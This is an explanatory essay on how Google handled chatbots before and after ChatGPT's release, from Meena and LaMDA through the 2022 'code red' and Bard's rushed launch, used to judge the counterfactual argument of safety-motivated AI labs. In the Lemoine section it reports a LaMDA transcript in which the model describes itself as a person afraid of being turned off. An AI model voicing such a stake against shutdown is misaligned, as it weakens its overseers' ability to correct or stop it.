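# Google's response to ChatGPT, and what it can show about how Google would have behaved without OpenAI

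## Why ask what Google would have done without OpenAI?

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in fluent prose. Google already had a similar program, LaMDA, which it had announced in 2021 but opened to the public only in narrow demonstrations. Within five months Google launched a public chatbot, Bard, and merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. It then began to release models faster. Whether and when Google would have done these things anyway matters partly as business history, but also for judging companies that say they build advanced AI for the sake of safety.

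### The technology and the companies

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. It adds each predicted word to the text and predicts again, and in this way it can write an essay or draft computer code. A chatbot is a product built on such a model that replies to messages users type. A company can train a model and use it internally for years before it releases a chatbot, so the dates of the two can be far apart. ChatGPT and its competitors rely on the transformer, a model design that Google researchers published in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*.

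OpenAI's founders planned it as a non-profit and, according to OpenAI's timeline, announced it in December 2015. By OpenAI's later account, they concluded in early 2017 that their goal of building AI that could do most of what people can do would take billions of dollars a year. Much of the money came from Microsoft, which sells workplace software and runs Bing, a small competitor to Google's search engine. Google had bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in January 2014 for roughly $500 million. Most observers considered Google the world leader in AI research until ChatGPT appeared, according to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*.

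Google earns most of its money from advertising. When someone searches for running shoes, Google shows ads along with the results, and the advertiser pays when the person clicks on one. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of $402.8 billion in its annual filing for 2025. Of this, $224.5 billion came from "Google Search & other", a category that also includes advertising on services such as Gmail and Maps. A chatbot that answers a question directly gives the user less reason to click on anything.

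Wrong answers are also a problem for a company that people use to look things up, as the analyst Dexter Thillien pointed out to O'Brien (2023), in *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*. Thillien also thought ChatGPT was too inaccurate, too out of date and too expensive to run to endanger Google's search business. Revenue in Alphabet's search category grew by $26.4 billion between 2024 and 2025, which is so far consistent with his view, though it may have other causes.

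### The claim that others would have built it anyway

A safety-motivated lab is an AI developer that justifies building advanced models by saying it will do so more safely than others would. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest case. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its models, calls the company's position a calculated bet. "If powerful AI is coming regardless", the company reasons, it is better to have safety-focused developers among those building the most capable models than to leave that work to others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stated the premise more flatly in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026): "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast."

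The idea is older than Anthropic, and it concerned Google from the beginning. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who later became OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from the court record of Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Musk wrote in 2016 that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) includes another email, in which he argued that only his car company, Tesla, could hope to become a counterweight to Google, and that even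 its chances were small.

I would trust these messages more than a company's later publicity, because they were private and written years before anyone had to defend the release of ChatGPT. But Altman was pitching a project to a possible donor, which gave him a reason to emphasize the threat from a competitor.

The argument for a lab taking part is that other companies will build the technology at about the same time anyway, and with less care. A lab that keeps up with them can test safety methods on the most capable models and put those methods into real products, so the world is safer if it takes part. This conclusion depends heavily on what the other companies would have done without the lab. If they would have arrived three months later, people have lost little time to prepare. If they would have arrived three years later, and after longer testing, people have lost three years, and the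 lab's greater care has to make up for that.

Google is the obvious company to look at because it had the research, the staff and the money, it answers to shareholders as other large firms do, and OpenAI's founders had it in mind. Meta and Amazon were also candidates, since both had built large language models by early 2023, as O'Brien noted.

Anthropic has acknowledged that a safety-motivated lab could make matters worse. In its essay *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it wrote that it must avoid letting safety research speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It said it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and began to deploy it only once the gap to the best public systems had narrowed. Matuschak, in his published notes on the essay, *Anthropic*, found it unpersuasive, in part because he saw no discussion of how Anthropic's actions would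 affect other labs. That is a little harsh, since the essay does mention the risk of speeding up deployment, but it doesn't estimate how large that risk is.

### Counterfactuals and baselines

Suppose a town's only bakery has charged $3 for a loaf for years. A second bakery opens and charges $2.50, and within a month the first does too. The newcomer caused the older bakery to cut its price, but a visitor who compares the two shops now would find the same price in both and conclude that the newcomer had made no difference.

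A counterfactual is what would have happened if some event had not occurred. In the bakery example, it is the price of bread in the same town without the second bakery. A baseline is the conduct with which a firm's actual conduct is compared. Ideally it is the counterfactual, so here a price near $3. The older bakery's price cut is reactive conduct, meaning something a firm would not have done, or not at that time, if a rival had not acted first. The visitor used the older bakery as a baseline, but it is a contaminated comparator because the newcomer had already changed its behaviour.

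The old price is not a perfect baseline either. Flour may have become cheaper, and the first bakery may have been about to cut its price to $2.80 anyway. The $3 price becomes a worse baseline as more time passes after the newcomer's arrival.

Someone who defends OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on the grounds that Google soon released a chatbot too may be making the visitor's mistake. The visitor to the town overlooks a benefit to customers, while OpenAI's defender would be overlooking a harm, if a faster pace of AI development is dangerous. But this is a mistake only if Google was reacting to ChatGPT, and accounts of that differ. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented Bard as part of "a natural journey" in his letter to investors for 2022 and did not mention OpenAI. O'Brien, however, cites a report that a Google team was asked in an internal memo to prioritize a response to ChatGPT.

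### Five kinds of conduct

A rival may change some parts of a firm's behaviour and leave others alone, so it helps to take Google's conduct apart.

The release date is the most visible part of Google's response to ChatGPT. Four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told O'Brien that Google did not want people to "produce stuff en masse without any controls", "not at this stage". Google announced Bard about three months after the interview. The change looks like a reaction to ChatGPT, although "not at this stage" had left room for a later release.

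Pre-release review is the testing and approval a model or product goes through inside a company before the public can use it. An earlier launch does not necessarily mean less review. A company can launch earlier by putting more people on the work and keeping the same tests, or by dropping some tests. Review can also increase while competition continues. Pichai told Kantrowitz, in *Sundar Pichai*, that Google took longer over Gemini 4 Argon, its 2026 flagship model, than over its other models because of what Argon could do. This is a chief executive's account of his own launch, so it deserves some caution.

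A firm cannot easily undo a merger, so Google's merger of Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023 may outlast whatever prompted it, unlike a hurried launch.

Openness about research means how much of what it learns a company publishes. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI built on it. A company in that position might well publish less to protect itself from competitors, but it could also have other motives. Anthropic generally withholds its work on making models more capable because, it says, it does not want to speed up the field. A drop in publications alone would therefore not show a company's motive.

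Alphabet's capital expenditure, mostly on data centres and servers, rose from $24.6 billion in 2021, the last full year before ChatGPT, to $91.4 billion in 2025. In its letter to shareholders, Alphabet (2026) planned to spend around $180 billion in 2026. Rivalry with OpenAI cannot account for all of the increase, because Google also rents computing power to other companies, and its cloud revenue rose by 36% in 2025. However, Pichai told Kantrowitz that the cloud business gives up short-term revenue so that Google can use the computing power for its most advanced models. The totals don't show how much of the increase would have happened without OpenAI.

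### Two different questions

"What would Google have done without OpenAI?" can mean two things, and people often merge them.

The question can mean what Google would have done if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT when it did. This version changes only that decision in November 2022. OpenAI still has its models, its engineers and Microsoft's money, and Google still knows this. Google would probably have launched its own chatbot later than it did, and Pichai has guessed at "maybe a few months". Google's conduct before ChatGPT's release is a fair baseline, because ChatGPT cannot have influenced it.

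"Without OpenAI" can also mean that OpenAI never existed, which would change the seven years before ChatGPT as well. Microsoft would have had to find another partner or rely on its own researchers. Altman had hoped to recruit many of the top fifty or so people in the field, and without OpenAI some of them would presumably have worked for Google. Anthropic might not exist in its present form, since several members of its founding team had led the training of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. Under this reading, Google's behaviour in 2021, for example, is not a clean baseline, because Google had by then spent years competing with OpenAI for staff and attention. A baseline unaffected by OpenAI would have to go back to 2015, before the transformer existed.

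Tom's Hardware says DeepMind's success was probably one of the major reasons for OpenAI's founding. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, hoped to enter the field "as a neutral group", according to a message quoted in a discussion of the *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*. Without OpenAI, people would still have feared Google, so somebody else might have started a similar organisation. But any substitute would also have needed billions of dollars a year, which only a few rich companies could pay.

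A defence of releasing ChatGPT depends on what Google would have done without that release, while a defence of founding OpenAI depends on what Google would have done if OpenAI had never existed. Google's behaviour in early 2023 is a poor guide to either, because Google was already reacting to ChatGPT. It is a much better guide to what Google would have done without Anthropic, at least until Claude became a serious competitor. Anthropic had no public chatbot when ChatGPT appeared, so its releases did not cause Google's hurry that winter.

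### Chronology

The dates below for ChatGPT and the Gemini models come from Goldman, and the last entry comes from Sunil (2026), *Sundar Pichai says Google Gemini AI hit 1 billion users*.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer design |
| 2021 | Google announces LaMDA, its conversational language model |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard, which it opens to the public on 21 March |
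| April 2023 | Google merges Google Brain and DeepMind as Google DeepMind |
| December 2023 | Google releases the first Gemini model |
| November 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3; about two weeks later Altman declares a "code red" at OpenAI |
| August 2026 | Pichai announces that more than 1 billion people use the Gemini app |

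## What was Google doing with chatbots before ChatGPT?

Google's conduct in the years before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 is the baseline for estimating how the company would have behaved without that release. It had built several chatbots, tested them in detail and published the results, but had let very few people outside Google use them.

### Transformers in Google Search

The transformer started out as a better way to translate. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) reported a score of 28.4 on an English-to-German test, more than 2 points above the best earlier result. The test measures how closely machine translations match human ones.

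Google also put transformers into its own products. BERT and later MUM, both transformers, help its search engine interpret queries. BigDATAwire (2021) contrasted them with LaMDA, which Google designed for conversation. According to The Decoder, Google set out a plan in September 2021 to add MUM to search gradually.

Before ChatGPT, Google was wary of models that write the answer, but not of transformers in general. When a chatbot gets a fact wrong, Google itself has told the user something false, whereas a search model that misreads a query gives the user a poor list of pages that other people wrote.

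### Meena

In January 2020 Google announced Meena, a chatbot that could talk about almost anything. It had 2.6 billion parameters (the numbers in a model that training adjusts), and Google trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversations.

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, scored Meena by paying people online to judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. If someone writes "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit almost anything, while a reply about Roger Federer is specific. The researchers needed the second question because a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" got 70% for making sense. On the average of the two scores, Meena got 79% and people got 86%. Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot, got 56%, MIT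 Technology Review reported.

The researchers also compared different versions of Meena and found a strong correlation between how well a version predicted the next word and how highly people rated its conversation. So nearly three years before ChatGPT, Google had evidence that it could get a better chatbot largely by training a better next-word predictor.

The public could not try Meena. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* that they were withholding a demo because of the challenges of safety and bias. They said Google might make the trained model available to researchers "in the coming months", but it never did.

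### How Google trained and tested LaMDA

Google announced LaMDA in May 2021. Pichai showed it holding conversations in the roles of Pluto and a paper aeroplane. No Google product used it yet, but 9to5Google reported that Google wanted to eventually use it in its voice assistant, search engine and office software.

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, January 2022) gives the fullest account. The largest version of the model had 137 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Meena. Google trained it on 1.56 trillion words, and half of the training data was dialogue from public forums. Training took 1,024 specialized chips almost 58 days. The researchers estimated that this was about 13% more computation than OpenAI had used for GPT-3, so Google was not behind OpenAI in the scale of its models.

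A model trained only to predict text will imitate whatever people wrote, including insults and falsehoods. Google therefore gave LaMDA further training, known as fine-tuning, on a much smaller set of examples that people had labelled. Paid workers held thousands of conversations with the model, and other workers rated its replies. LaMDA then learned to predict those ratings for its own replies. When a user writes something, the finished system works in steps:

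1. It writes several candidate replies.
2. It estimates how likely raters would be to find each one unsafe, and discards those that fail a set threshold.
3. It ranks the rest by 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting), where P is the predicted probability that raters would apply the label.
4. It uses the top candidate.

Google also trained LaMDA to check and revise its draft replies using a search system, a calculator and a translator. In one of Google's examples, the draft gives the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31, the search system returns 35, and the final reply gives 35.

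Thoppilan and colleagues tested quality, safety and groundedness. For quality, raters judged whether replies in 1,477 short dialogues were sensible, specific and interesting, and each label needed the agreement of at least three of five raters. For safety, the researchers used 1,458 turns from conversations in which people had deliberately tried to provoke bad replies. They counted a reply as safe if it broke none of the objectives they had drawn from Google's AI Principles, such as avoiding harm and unfair bias. For groundedness, they used 784 turns and calculated what share of the replies that made claims about the outside world were supported by an authoritative source.

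| Share of replies that were | After basic training | After all fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensible | 80.2% | 92.3% |
| Specific | 49.8% | 79.0% |
| Interesting | 15.8% | 25.7% |
| Safe | 88.0% | 95.2% |
| Grounded | 57.9% | 73.2% |

Making the model bigger did little for safety. Before fine-tuning, a version with 2 billion parameters scored 84.8%, compared with 88.0% for a version almost seventy times its size. Fine-tuning helped much more, but the finished model still had faults that would matter in a public product. More than a quarter of its replies that made factual claims had no support in a known source. About 4.8% of its replies to provocative messages were unsafe, though ordinary users would presumably provoke it less.

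One published conversation shows LaMDA's problem with facts. A user asked when Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space, had landed on the moon. LaMDA correctly replied, twice, that he had not. When the user then asked what he had collected in space, it replied that he had brought back moon rock.

The researchers described LaMDA as a recipe from which Google could eventually make versions for particular products, not as a system ready for the public. They warned that their testers had mostly found common problems and missed rare ones.

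### The models of 2022

Google also published a paper in 2022 on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. It did not open PaLM to the public that year.

In May 2022 Google researchers presented Imagen, which makes pictures from written descriptions. A language model converts the description into numbers, and a second model uses them to turn random noise into a small picture by removing the noise in steps. Two more models enlarge the picture. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compares Imagen with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. On a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, where lower is better, Imagen scored 7.27 and DALL-E 2 scored 10.39. Human raters also preferred Imagen on a set of 200 harder descriptions, though this is slightly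 weaker evidence because the Google team wrote or collected the descriptions itself.

Google nevertheless released neither the code nor a public demo. Saharia and colleagues explained that people could use such a tool for harassment and misinformation, and that part of the training data came from a public collection in which an outside audit had found pornography and racist slurs. Their own early checks also showed that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. They strongly cautioned against using such models in any public product without close attention to the training data.

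In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, Google-owned DeepMind described a chatbot called Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. Sparrow could write a search query based on the conversation, send it to Google Search, and use the returned text as evidence for its reply. It was a research system, and the public could not use it.

### The AI Test Kitchen and the Lemoine episode

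Google began to open access to LaMDA before ChatGPT, but only slightly. At its developer conference in May 2022, it introduced the AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying out unfinished AI. Pichai said there that "we need people to experience the technology and provide feedback", as BigDATAwire reported. He acknowledged that LaMDA could still produce inaccurate or offensive replies.

People had to register their interest in the app, and Google let them in gradually. It began in August with small groups of Android users in the United States and planned to add iPhone users within weeks, according to Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot*. When the app reached New Zealand in October, Google (2022) described its contents as experimental demos, not finished products.

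In one of the three demos, the user named a place and LaMDA described it or suggested ways to explore it. Another broke a goal, such as planting a garden, into smaller tasks. The third tested whether LaMDA could keep to a subject in an open-ended conversation "about dogs and only dogs", a phrase of Google's quoted in ETCentric's *Google Debuts AI Test Kitchen, LaMDA Language Generator*.

The narrow scope of LaMDA's public test lowered the chance of harmful or embarrassing output, but it also limited what Google could learn about how people would use a general chatbot. Google had reason to be careful. ZDNet's *Google opens up its experimental AI chatbot for public testing* reports that people Google had hired or assigned to attack the model before the launch found further harmful outputs, which were subtle enough for earlier tests to miss.

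Between the app's announcement and its opening, LaMDA became famous because Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, argued that it was sentient, meaning able to have feelings and experiences. He submitted transcripts of nine conversations, and in one of them LaMDA produced text that described it as a person afraid of being turned off. Google put him on leave in early June 2022. It said he had broken confidentiality by hiring a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist and by speaking to a member of the House Judiciary Committee, according to *LaMDA Comes Alive*. A Google spokesperson told *The Washington Post* that there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and plenty of evidence against it.

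The transcripts are weak evidence of sentience, because LaMDA learned to talk by imitating people, who describe themselves as people. Thoppilan and colleagues had noticed a similar effect when they had the model play Mount Everest. It sometimes slipped out of the role, and they thought this was probably because its training data mostly showed "people acting as people (and not as mountains)". Months before Lemoine's claim became public, they had also warned that users might attribute a personality to such systems.

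The episode led the press to use the word "sentient" in coverage of Google's chatbot. Engadget put it in a headline, and Gizmodo joked about it in a later report. The episode may have made executives more nervous, but Google still opened the Test Kitchen about two and a half months after suspending Lemoine.

### The reasons Google gave

Google named errors and offensive output as problems well before ChatGPT came out, so these concerns were not just a later excuse for falling behind. It gave safety and bias as reasons for withholding Meena in 2020. In its 2021 post announcing LaMDA, the company mentioned misleading information, hateful speech and bias, and wrote that "being Google" it cared a lot about whether the model stuck to facts. As a search company, Google may well have held a chatbot to a higher standard than other companies would.

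Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the executives gave their own staff much the same explanation. CNBC reported that employees at a company-wide meeting in December 2022 asked whether ChatGPT was a "missed opportunity" for Google. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI work, answered that Google faced much more "reputational risk" from wrong answers and so was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to the CNBC extract in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. He also granted that such chatbots met a need people seemed to have (9to5Google, 2022).

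By then Dean and Pichai had to defend a decision that many of their employees doubted, so their statements are weaker evidence. But they agree with what Google had published earlier, except that Dean and Pichai emphasized reputation where Google had previously written about responsibility.

Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, thought Google's main concern was its reputation. He told Kantrowitz, in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, that public relations was "always top of mind for leaders". He said Google was also influenced by Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and that soon began to post Nazi messages. He thought OpenAI worried little about publicity, and that it released what it considered reasonable and then worked with its users on the problems.

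Nemade was close to the work, but he was speaking almost a year after ChatGPT appeared, when the story of Google's missed chance was already familiar. He co-authored the Meena paper but is not listed as an author of the January 2022 LaMDA paper, so he may have known less about later decisions. He is still a useful witness because he had no obvious need to protect the company.

He also recalled that his team had suggested products such as video game characters with more complex personalities and a program that would phone users to help them escape awkward situations. Video game characters don't need to be factually accurate, so the fear of factual errors can hardly explain why Google didn't use LaMDA for them. The fear of offensive output could explain it, and so could a general reluctance to put Google's name on something unpredictable.

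Concern for users and concern for reputation are hard to tell apart here, because a chatbot that insults someone both harms that person and embarrasses Google. Google's researchers voluntarily published measurements of their models' faults, which counts against a purely cosmetic motive. But "safety" in these papers mostly meant avoiding insults, bias, bad advice and falsehoods, not the large-scale dangers that worry safety-motivated labs such as Anthropic. Google's record before ChatGPT is therefore fairly good evidence that a profit-driven firm will hold back a product that could embarrass it, but much weaker evidence about how it would treat a model that is dangerous in a way customers would not notice. None of the public explanations mentioned advertising revenue, though a company would be unlikely to volunteer that reason.

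Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who helped build LaMDA, left Google to found Character.AI, a chatbot company. Shazeer had also helped invent the transformer. A footnote in the LaMDA paper shows that both had left by the time it came out. The press later reported that they left partly because Google refused to release the chatbot. If that is right, Google was already losing staff because of its caution, and would have had at least one new chatbot competitor even without ChatGPT.

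### Was Google already reacting to OpenAI?

Pichai told the *New York Times* podcast Hard Fork in March 2023 that Google had followed GPT-2 and GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2019 and 2020, years before ChatGPT. Google's papers confirm this and show that its research drew on OpenAI's work.

In 2020 Adiwardana and Luong introduced Meena, writing that it had 1.7 times the capacity of GPT-2 and was trained on 8.5 times as much data. They thanked Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, for comments on drafts of the paper. In their paper on LaMDA, Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that work on GPT-3 and a related study had inspired them to examine how performance changes with a model's size. They gave LaMDA a role through a few opening lines of dialogue, and likened this to the prompts people used with GPT-3. Google researchers also compared Imagen with DALL-E 2, using DALL-E 2 images with permission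 from OpenAI researchers.

Some of this would have happened anyway. Google was already working on chatbots before GPT-3, starting with Meena, and LaMDA continued that work. Imagen appeared only weeks after DALL-E 2, too soon to be a response to it, and its makers called the two projects concurrent. OpenAI also used Google's ideas, since every GPT model uses Google's transformer. The two companies competed closely in research, so it is difficult to say what Google's papers would have looked like without OpenAI.

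Google's decisions about release show much less sign of OpenAI's influence. The table sets out what outsiders could use.

| Date | System | What Google made public | Access for outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2020 | Meena | Paper and sample conversations | None |
| May 2021 | LaMDA | Stage demonstration, then a paper in January 2022 | None until August 2022 |
| 2022 | PaLM | Paper | None |
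| May 2022 | Imagen | Paper and sample pictures | None at publication |
| August 2022 | LaMDA in the AI Test Kitchen | Three narrow demos | Small groups who had registered |
| September 2022 | Sparrow | Paper from DeepMind | None |

OpenAI had sold outside developers access to GPT-3 since 2020, and Google's response, if it was one, was research. The same was true of Imagen, which followed OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Only the AI Test Kitchen app could have been a small reaction to competitors, since it came after both OpenAI products. But Google said it wanted feedback, and an app with a waiting list and a demo about dogs was poorly suited to taking customers from competitors.

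OpenAI may even have encouraged Google's caution at first. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for most of 2019 because it feared misuse, and Google did much the same when it declined to release Meena a few months later. OpenAI later changed its practice, while Google mostly did not. Without OpenAI, Google might have been a little less careful in 2020.

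## What was the code red, and was Bard rushed?

Google became less cautious about chatbots soon after ChatGPT came out. On 21 December 2022, three weeks after the release, Grant and Metz reported in the *New York Times* that Google's management had declared a "code red", which they likened to pulling the fire alarm. By the end of March 2023, Google had opened Bard to the public, although some of its own reviewers had tried to stop the launch. By then, Pichai had also denied issuing a code red. There is good evidence that Google was reacting to ChatGPT that winter, though the evidence for what Google did is stronger than the evidence that anyone there called it a "code red".

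### The report and Pichai's denial

Grant and Metz cited a memo and an audio recording from inside Google as evidence that Pichai had taken part in a series of meetings on AI strategy and upended the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. They also reported that Google had moved staff from research, Trust and Safety (the department that deals with harmful uses of its products) and other departments to help build and release new AI products. The reassignments were to last until a conference that Google expected to hold in May. The article did not attribute the phrase "code red" to a named speaker or a quoted document.

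Other outlets soon named Pichai. Engadget's *Google's experimental ChatGPT rivals include a search bot*, for example, citing the *New York Times*, reported that he had declared the code red and wanted to unveil at least 20 AI products in 2023. So Pichai was being asked about his own reported actions when Newton and Roose (2023), in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT*, asked him on their podcast what a code red was and how life at Google changed after he declared one.

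Pichai laughed and said he had not issued a code red. He said he had seen that AI was at a "point of inflection" and wanted to pool the company's resources to meet it. He was asking teams to move with urgency and working with them on how to turn large language models into useful products. He said Google had a responsibility to deliver after investing so much. Other people, he said, had "probably sent emails saying there is a code red", perhaps to get things done, and he did not want to quibble. He added that since 2015 he had wanted the company to put AI first.

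Pichai denied only that he had issued the order himself, and he confirmed the urgency. The New York Times' article about the interview, *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023), attributed the order to "someone in management", and the two hosts joked at the end of the episode that they still did not know who had issued it.

Pichai's account and the reporting differ more on the cause. In this answer he pointed to the state of the technology and Google's long investment in it, and did not mention ChatGPT. If those were the only causes, Google might have hurried at about the same time without OpenAI.

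### What changed inside Google

The best evidence against that reading is a memo to the team that worked on LaMDA. CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors* (2023) quotes the memo, which began "As a result of ChatGPT" and said the team was to prioritize a response over other projects in the short term. Google also warned some employees to stop attending certain unrelated meetings. The memo was meant to tell engineers what to work on, and whoever wrote it had no obvious reason to credit a competitor unless ChatGPT was the reason for the new priority. Pichai was speaking to journalists, with investors and customers listening, so the memo deserves more weight on this point.

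CNBC also described Atlas, a project in Google's cloud unit, as a "code red" effort to respond to ChatGPT. So people inside the company were probably using the phrase, as Pichai partly conceded.

Pichai's own part in the hurry is also fairly clear. The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* draws on a recording of Jen Gennai, the director of Google's Responsible Innovation group, telling her staff about a meeting held after ChatGPT's release. At that meeting, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told the research and safety executives on its Advanced Technology Review Council that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI and that they should fast-track AI projects. By Gennai's account he asked for their concerns and added "Let's get in line", though some executives said they would maintain safety standards. This is a second-hand account of what Walker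 said, but Gennai was in the room, and she was speaking to colleagues.

Newton also said on the podcast that Google had tied many employees' promotions and bonuses to AI goals. He called this his understanding and gave no source, so it is weaker evidence than the rest.

It is less clear what Google had planned for 2023 before ChatGPT came out. At the staff meeting in December 2022, Pichai and Jeff Dean hinted that Google might release similar products the following year, but ChatGPT had already been out for two weeks. The reporting on the code red gives no launch date that Google had set before ChatGPT's release.

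### The founders come back

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had taken a hands-off approach to the company for years. In January 2023 the *New York Times* reported that they had met executives to discuss its AI strategy. Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* presented this as part of the response to OpenAI.

Pichai played this down too. He told Newton and Roose that both men were active board members and that he had called them because it was an exciting moment. He said they had held a few meetings and that Brin had been spending time with Google's engineers "for a while now". Pichai did not say when Brin had started doing this, but if it was before December, ChatGPT cannot have brought him back.

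The founders' involvement lasted much longer than the emergency. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that Brin had been "in the weeds, programming" on the Gemini models and that Page was helping with strategy, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*. ChatGPT probably affected when they returned, but Brin's three years of programming look more like personal interest, which might have drawn him back eventually anyway.

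### How Google built Bard

The fullest account of Bard's development is a March 2025 WIRED report that draws on more than 50 current and former employees. Google set a deadline of 100 days for building a competitor to ChatGPT. About 100 people worked on it, and about 80,000 employees helped to test it. The dates fit this account, although the employees may remember the scramble as more dramatic than it was, two years later. A 100-day period starting in December 2022 would have ended between 11 March and 10 April 2023, and Bard opened on 21 March.

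| Date | Days after ChatGPT's release | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 December 2022 | 21 | The *New York Times* reports the code red |
| 31 January 2023 | 62 | CNBC reports that Google staff are testing new chatbots |
| 2 February | 64 | Microsoft invites journalists to an event on 7 February |
| 6 February | 68 | Google announces Bard |
| 7 February | 69 | Microsoft presents a version of Bing with a chatbot |
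| 8 February | 70 | Journalists find an error in Google's advertisement for Bard |
| 21 March | 111 | Google opens Bard to some members of the public |

Google already had LaMDA, so the team's job in those 100 days was to turn it into something outsiders could use. By late January employees were testing Apprentice Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA that had replaced Meena inside the company. It looked much like ChatGPT. Employees typed a question into a box, read the answer and gave feedback.

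Google also compared LaMDA with ChatGPT by giving them the same prompts. In one riddle, three women are in a room, two of them have just given birth, and the babies' fathers walk in. LaMDA correctly counted seven people, and ChatGPT counted five. But a note in another internal document described it as amazing that ChatGPT would be hired as a level 3 engineer after a coding interview at Google. CNBC, which saw the documents, found no statement of how LaMDA would have done in the same interview.

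One leaked answer shows Apprentice Bard inventing facts, a problem that Google had known about since its LaMDA paper. A tester asked whether Google, which had just cut 12,000 jobs, would lay off more people. The chatbot said this was unlikely, partly because Google's share price had risen by 70% since January 2022. Alphabet's shares had actually lost 40% of their value in 2022 (Coulter and Bensinger, 2023, *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*). So Google's testers had seen the chatbot invent a figure about Google itself at least a week before the public saw Bard make a mistake.

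### The announcement

Google probably announced Bard when it did because of Microsoft, which was about to add a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to Bing. On Thursday 2 February, Microsoft invited an editor at Search Engine Land, a trade publication, to a briefing the following Tuesday. The invitation mentioned no plans for a livestream, according to Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?*. Google announced Bard on the Monday, less than 24 hours before the briefing, but at first gave access only to a group it called trusted testers.

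The Bard project itself was not a reaction to this event. CNBC had reported on Apprentice Bard two days before the invitation, and the memo to the LaMDA team named only ChatGPT.

Google's advertisement showed Bard answering a question about which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to tell a nine-year-old about. One of Bard's suggestions was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but the Very Large Telescope, a ground-based European observatory, had taken them in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, shortly before Google's own presentation.

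Alphabet's shares then fell by nearly 8%, from $108 to around $99, according to Fortune (2023), or by as much as 9%, a loss of $100 billion in market value, according to Coulter and Bensinger at Reuters. Both can be right, since Fortune used a midday price and Reuters the largest fall during the day. Investors had reasons to sell besides Bard's wrong answer, which the drop is often blamed on. Google's presentation gave no details of how or when it would add the technology to search, and Microsoft had shown its new Bing the day before.

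A Google spokesperson said the error showed the importance of rigorous testing, "something that we're kicking off this week" with the trusted testers. So Google announced Bard before outsiders began testing it. Nobody at the company seems to have checked the answer in the advertisement, although a web search would have corrected it.

Many employees were also unhappy with the announcement. In internal messages and jokes that CNBC saw, they called it "rushed", "botched" and "un-Googley", and several blamed Pichai personally, according to gHacks' *Google employees criticize Bard's botched announcement*. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, answered critics at a staff meeting that month. In a leaked recording that Fortune (2023) described, he said the race was in "the very first minute of a new game".

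Staff also disagreed about what Bard was for. Before the announcement, executives had repeatedly said that the technology could become part of search. A few weeks later Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, told employees that Bard was a separate product and said of search, "we already have a product for that". Employees told CNBC that the changing answers confused them. If Google had planned Bard for a year, it would probably have settled this before announcing it.

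At the US government's antitrust trial over Google's search business, a government lawyer suggested to Elizabeth Reid, a vice president of search at Google, that the company had rushed Bard out after Microsoft's announcement about Bing. Bloomberg Law's *Google VP Says Bard Chatbot Wasn’t Rushed Out to Beat Microsoft* (2023) reports that Reid, under oath, acknowledged Bard's wrong answer but denied that Google had rushed. She said that Microsoft's announcement had also contained errors, and that Google had hesitated because the technology was new and made mistakes.

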